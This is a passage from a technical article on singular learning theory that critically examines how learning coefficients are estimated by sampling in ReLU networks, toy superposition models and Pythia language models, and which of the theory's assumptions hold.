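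Because the number of detectable modes grows like (log n)^2, Vaintrob also predicts that, before the limit, the estimated coefficient should grow like (log n)^2 and the free energy like (log n)^3. He sampled the network at a range of temperatures and found growth of this form, but warns that sampling at low temperatures is unreliable. He still regards the estimates as a useful measure of the volume of good parameters at a given tolerance, but objects to reading them as properties of a singularity, except in linear and shallow quadratic models with symmetric tasks, and in models with perhaps 20 parameters.

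Watanabe concludes from the gap between fixed and trainable incoming weights that singularities remain essential in wide networks. In the example, the two asymptotic coefficients are 64 and 5.65. But his own derivation shows the delay. With one output and fixed incoming weights, n times the generalization error is close to half the sum of

n v/(n v + 1)

over the eigenvalues v of the matrix of mean products of the hidden units' outputs. Each eigenvalue counts only once n exceeds 1/v, and most of them are extremely small. At a million data points, the network with fixed weights also has an effective coefficient of at most about 1.5, so the large asymptotic difference cannot yet show in its predictions.

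The delay depends on the activation. A linear network has only one mode in this example, so its coefficient of 1/2 appears early. The squared Hermite coefficients of ReLU fall like k^(-5/2), far more slowly than those of tanh. Vaintrob notes that non-smooth activations have less extreme spectra.

A ReLU network can have a long delay for another reason. An example is a network with 128 ReLU units, no biases and one standard normal input, where the true function is zero. Units with positive incoming weights respond only to positive inputs, and the others only to negative inputs. In general, the units' contributions must therefore cancel separately for positive and negative inputs, which gives lambda = 1. But if all the incoming weights have the same sign, the output is already zero on one side, and lambda is 1/2. Under a symmetric prior, the weights all have the same sign with probability 2^(-127),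 which adds 88 to the free energy of that region. So the global learning coefficient is 1/2, but the free energy grows like log n rather than (1/2) log n until n is about 10^76.

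## Learning coefficients measured on real networks

Nobody can work out the learning coefficient of a network of realistic size by hand, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Lau and colleagues derived the usual estimator using Watanabe's theorem, but people apply the estimator to ReLU networks and language models, where some of the theorem's assumptions fail and others are hard to check.

### The estimator

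Start from a trained parameter w*. Draw parameters w from the density proportional to

exp(-n beta L_n(w) - gamma |w - w*|^2/2), with beta = 1/log n,

and compute

lambda-hat = n beta × (mean of L_n(w) over the draws - L_n(w*)).

Without the gamma term, if the excess loss in some direction is h w^2/2, the draws are normal with variance 1/(n beta h) and the mean excess loss is 1/(2 n beta). The direction therefore contributes 1/2 to n beta times the mean excess loss, whatever the curvature h. A direction with excess loss w^4 contributes 1/4, and a flat direction contributes nothing. More generally, n beta times the mean of K tends to lambda whenever the volume law holds. With beta = 1/log n, the mean of n L_n(w) is n L_n(w*) + lambda log n to leading order, which matches the free energy.

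The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which computes each gradient step on a small batch of data and adds Gaussian noise with variance equal to the step size.

In the formula, w* is a minimum of the population loss L, but in practice it comes from training on the same data used for the estimate. This reuse is harmless in a regular model with d parameters, where the minimum of L_n gives an estimate of d/2. Using the minimum of L instead would lower the estimate by d/(2 log n) on average, or about 7 percent at a million data points.

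### What the justification assumes

| Assumption | ReLU network, real data | Transformer with GELU, real data |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic log likelihood | Fails, though the volume law often survives | Holds for bounded weights |
| w* is a local minimum of L | Unverified, since training minimises L_n and stops early | Unverified |
| No nearby minimum has a smaller coefficient | Unknown | Unknown |
| Relatively finite variance near w* | Unknown | Unknown |
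| gamma keeps the sampler local without replacing the loss | Depends on the settings | Depends on the settings |
| n large enough for the limit | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Sampler has converged | Often only in steep directions | Often only in steep directions |

Lau and colleagues state most of these conditions themselves. They write that "it is unclear how reasonable it is to assume" relatively finite variance on real data.

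### Deep linear networks

Deep linear networks are the main test for estimates of the learning coefficient because their true coefficients are known. Lau and colleagues generated random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters, with 54 to 100 networks in each class. They lowered the rank of each weight matrix with probability one half, to make the true parameters more varied. They then used each network to label between 100,000 and a million random inputs. The estimates followed the theoretical values across the whole range, both at the true parameter and at one that gradient descent found.

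In this test the loss is a polynomial, the truth is realizable, and w* is a minimum or close to one. The test therefore shows that the sampler can work at scale, but does not test it on losses with kinks or on real data.

The comparison is also between global theoretical coefficients and local estimates. Lau and colleagues did not expect the two to differ much. However, in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, a linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs has local coefficients of 7 and 10.5 at two parameters that compute the same rank-one map. The global coefficient is 7. The larger value occurs where the outgoing matrix has rank 1 and the incoming one has full rank, and random rank reduction can easily produce such a point. An accurate sampler's estimate there would differ from the theoretical value.

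### How far the sampler gets

For ReLU networks, Lau and colleagues compared their sampler with a slower one that uses the full data set and corrects for numerical errors. On a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two samplers' estimates agreed for every sample size from 100 to 100,000. But both samplers started at the same parameter and used the same step size, so both could have missed the same regions of parameter space.

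One can calculate how far a chain gets if the loss is quadratic. Let T be the number of steps times the step size. In a direction with curvature h, the chain reaches a fraction

1 - exp(-(gamma + n beta h) T)

of its equilibrium variance. At equilibrium the direction contributes 1/2 × h/(h + gamma/(n beta)), so it counts at half weight when h = gamma/(n beta). The table applies both formulas to published settings.

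| Experiment | n beta | gamma | T | Curvature for half weight | Curvature for 95 percent of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear networks, 100 million parameters | 72,400 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.04 |
| ReLU network, handwritten digits | 5,450 | 100 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| ResNet18, small photographs | 4,620 | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 1.1 |

In the ResNet18 experiment (an image classifier with ReLU units), a direction with curvature 0.01 should contribute 0.49, but by the end of the chain it contributes only 0.014. Lau and colleagues advise lengthening the chain until the sampled loss stops rising, and warn that the estimate can be far too low even when the loss is rising only slowly. Many weakly curved directions would produce such a slow rise.

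The digit classifier has 1.9 million parameters and an estimated coefficient of about 1,000. Given the table, this is probably closer to a count of steep directions than to a volume exponent. Comparisons under identical settings can still be informative. Across 80 training runs per method, Lau and colleagues found lower estimates for entropy-SGD, a training method designed to find regions with low local free energy, than for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. For ResNet18, larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Lau and colleagues caution that these values cannot be calibrated, because nobody knows the true coefficients.

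### A ReLU model with exact values

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, study a ReLU network small enough for exact calculation. It squeezes six inputs into two dimensions and reconstructs them as

ReLU(W^T W x + b),

where W has six columns, which are points in the plane. Each data point has a single nonzero coordinate, chosen at random, with a value uniform on [0, 1]. The average loss has a closed form, which is a rational function of the 18 parameters on each of finitely many regions.

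At several critical points the columns form a regular polygon. At the hexagon, the loss grows quadratically in every direction except a rotation of the plane, so lambda = 17/2 = 8.5. At the pentagon, the sixth column is zero and the sixth bias is negative, so the sixth output is always zero and the sixth input does not affect the other outputs. Three more parameters can vary freely, so lambda = 14/2 = 7. The loss is analytic near both points, even though the network isn't. The pentagon's extra free directions exist because ReLU is exactly zero for negative inputs, and a smooth activation would generally remove them.

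The pentagon has a mean squared error of 0.0687 and the hexagon 0.0482, so the posterior should move from the pentagon to the hexagon as data accumulate. Chen and colleagues sampled from the full posterior for ten data sets at each size n and sorted the samples by shape. The switch occurred between 600 and 700 data points, close to the 600 or so that their free energy formula had predicted. With the squared errors halved to get log losses, the terms in n and log n alone would put the switch near 1,000, so the agreement also depends on the constant terms.

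The formula assumes relatively finite variance within each region. This assumption fails for the pentagon, where the network can ignore any one of the six inputs. All six choices have the same population loss but give different likelihoods, as in the section on tied distributions, and the posterior favours ignoring whichever input matters least in the sample. At 600 data points, the free energy of the best choice is about 2.8 lower than that of an average one, while the difference in penalties, (3/2) log n, is 9.6. The hexagon avoids this problem because every input plays the same role in it.

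The loss is differentiable but not analytic at the square, where four columns of length 1 meet at right angles and the biases are zero, because its second derivatives depend on the direction of approach. For the version with four inputs, Chen and colleagues count directions separately in each region around the point and report the values 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5.

However, the volume exponent is a single number, here 5.5. To leading order, the loss increases when an angle between neighbouring columns falls below 90 degrees and does not change when the angle rises above 90. The four angles add up to 360 degrees, so one can grow only if another shrinks. The loss therefore grows quadratically in all 11 directions other than rotation. The smaller values on the list come from treating some directions as flat because they do not appear in one region's formula, even though moving in such a direction soon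 leads out of that region.

In other cases the smallest value on the list is correct. If two neighbouring outputs are dead, the list is 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The angle between the two dead columns can shrink while the other three angles grow, without raising the loss. A solid cone of angles is optimal, and only the lengths and biases of the two live columns have to be accurate, so lambda = 2.

Chen and colleagues also tested the sampling estimator. With 5,000 data points and step sizes chosen by hand for each group of critical points, the estimates were close to the exact values at the pentagon and hexagon, and the ordering of the critical points matched the theory. Chen and colleagues discarded any chain that spent more than 5 percent of its samples below the starting loss, because chains started at critical points with higher loss often moved into regions of lower loss. They used the same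 settings throughout when estimating along training runs, and some of those estimates were negative.

During training by gradient descent, the loss fell in steps and the estimated learning coefficient rose with each step. This resembles the Bayesian sequence, except that the switch from pentagon to hexagon never appeared in training.

### A theorem for analytic losses, tested on ReLU

*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* also tests its theorem on GELU and ReLU networks. Under the theorem, the Hessian's rank is at most twice the local learning coefficient. The networks had three normally distributed inputs, and the true function was zero. At each of five parameter settings, some units in the last hidden layer had zero incoming weights and the others had zero outgoing weights, so the output was zero. The study estimated the coefficient from 1,024 input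 samples and compared twice the estimate with the Hessian's eigenvalues.

For GELU networks, twice the estimated learning coefficient was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues. The study found no clear support for this bound in ReLU networks and attributes this to ReLU not being analytic.

The exact coefficients suggest a more mixed explanation. At the first parameter of the ReLU network with one hidden layer of five units, all outgoing weights are zero and the incoming weights are random. The population loss is analytic there, with rank 5 and lambda = 5/2, so the theorem holds with equality. Any clear violation at that parameter would have to come from the estimate.

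At the second parameter, one unit has zero incoming weights and a nonzero outgoing weight, and ReLU prevents the Hessian from existing. When the unit's three incoming weights grow in the direction of another unit's weights, the other unit's outgoing weight can cancel the effect. Six conditions are then enough to keep the output at zero, which gives lambda = 3. But the cancellation works in only one direction along each such line, so the second derivatives in the two directions differ. Software that sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 would report a Hessian rank of 4, which satisfies the inequality but does not describe the loss.

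### Language models and compression

The true learning coefficients of language models are not known, so Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, check estimates against compressibility instead. A network whose loss tolerates large changes in its weights should be easy to compress and have a small learning coefficient.

Their theorem concerns a code in two parts. The sender first transmits a distribution from the model, then the data encoded with that distribution. If the truth is realizable, some code of this kind exceeds the ideal length by

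lambda log n - (m-1) log log n + O_p(1).

The appendix lists the assumptions, which include a compact parameter set, an analytic log likelihood and relatively finite variance. Urdshals and colleagues call the assumption of independent data "a severe theoretical weakness" for language and reduce the problem by treating each full context window as one data point.

The link to practical compression is a less formal argument about quantization, which rounds each weight to a grid. If a grid cell must have no more volume than the region where K is below e, then the number of bits per weight is about

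(lambda/d) log2(1/e).

Comparing volumes does not ensure that the grid cell fits inside the region, as Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge. For K = w1^2 with w2 free and e = 0.0001, the volume rule allows a grid spacing of about 0.1, but w1 needs a spacing of about 0.01.

They measured Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters at many stages of training. For each model at each stage, they found the smallest number of grid values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. This number rose linearly with the estimated learning coefficient over a wide range of training. The linear fits, which excluded some stages, had R^2 of at least 0.98.

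This is good evidence that the estimate tracks something about robustness to rounding, but weaker evidence for the formula. The formula predicts the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of grid values. At a tolerance of 0.5 it gives lambda/d bits per weight, which cannot exceed 1/2, while the grid used in the experiments always needs at least 2 bits. Both measured quantities tend to rise during training, so this shared trend could explain part of the correlation. The relationship was looser for other kinds of compression. When weight matrices were replaced by products of smaller ones, the largest model levelled off late in training, and the results for removing attention heads were too irregular to compare.

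The sampler settings raise a further question about what these estimates measure. Urdshals and colleagues use n beta = 30 and gamma = 300, because beta = 1/log n did not give stable estimates. By the formula above, a direction then counts at half weight only if its curvature is 10. If most curvatures are well below that, the estimate is close to

(n beta / (2 gamma)) × the sum of all curvatures,

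or 0.05 times the trace of the Hessian. This is a conventional measure of flatness, and Lau and colleagues point out that their estimator resembles such measures. It depends on how the weights are scaled, unlike the learning coefficient. Flatness also predicts robustness to rounding, so the correlation with compressibility does not show that the sampler is measuring a volume exponent.

Urdshals and colleagues estimate learning coefficients in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters, and they call these values unrealistic. They also say that existing convergence theorems for the sampler do not cover all neural networks, and that they do not fully understand the effect of temperature. They therefore compare estimates only within one model, at fixed settings, hypothesizing that the bias stays similar throughout training.

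### Does the kink matter?

There are three main arguments that ReLU's non-analyticity is unimportant. The strongest is that volume scaling does not need analyticity, which is a theorem for globally subanalytic losses. This theorem justifies speaking of a learning coefficient for many ReLU networks, but it does not control the noise or guarantee that a sampler finds the coefficient.

The previous section showed that replacing the activation can change lambda, so the argument that smooth activations perform about as well as ReLU applies only to accuracy.

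The remaining argument, that no network has a true kink because computers store weights with finite precision, would also eliminate the learning coefficient. On a finite grid, V(e) stops shrinking once only the best grid points remain, so the exponent is 0 for every model, smooth or not. The grid also has little effect in practice. For K = w^2 and a 16-bit grid on [-1, 1], it becomes noticeable only at about a billion data points.

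Critics reply that ReLU networks have features that analytic models lack, especially rescaling symmetry and dead units. The toy model supports this, since one ignored input lowers the coefficient by 1.5. A sampler accounts for dead units without any special adjustment, but only if it stays where those units are inactive. Suppose the sixth bias in the pentagon is -0.001. The exact local coefficient is still 7, but a sampler that moves the bias by 0.02 can switch the unit on, which lowers both the loss and the estimate.

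The other criticism is that an estimate at finite n may not describe any singularity. Vaintrob's sample-size argument and the 2020 comparison of ReLU with SiLU both support this criticism, which also applies to smooth networks. The estimates can still measure the volume of good parameters at a given tolerance if the sampler has converged and gamma is small enough. Many published settings do not clearly meet these conditions.

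For text, the question about analyticity has a fairly clear answer. Suppose that a data point has finitely many possible values, such as all token sequences of a fixed length, and that relatively finite variance holds with constant c. Let q_n(x) be the fraction of the sample equal to x, and let chi^2 be n times the sum of (q_n(x) - q(x))^2 / q(x) over the possible values. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives, for all parameters at once,

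|n K_n(w) - n K(w)| ≤ (chi^2 × n E[f^2])^(1/2) ≤ (chi^2/c)^(1/2) (n K(w))^(1/2).

The mean of chi^2 is one less than the number of possible values, so it stays bounded as n grows. This is the noise bound required in the section on subanalytic losses. Together with the volume law, it gives the full free energy formula for a ReLU transformer with bounded weights, up to a bounded random remainder.

That remainder may be very large. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already gives 2.5 billion sequences of length two, so the bound gives little information at realistic sample sizes. The argument also assumes relatively finite variance, which nobody has verified for a language model with either kind of activation.
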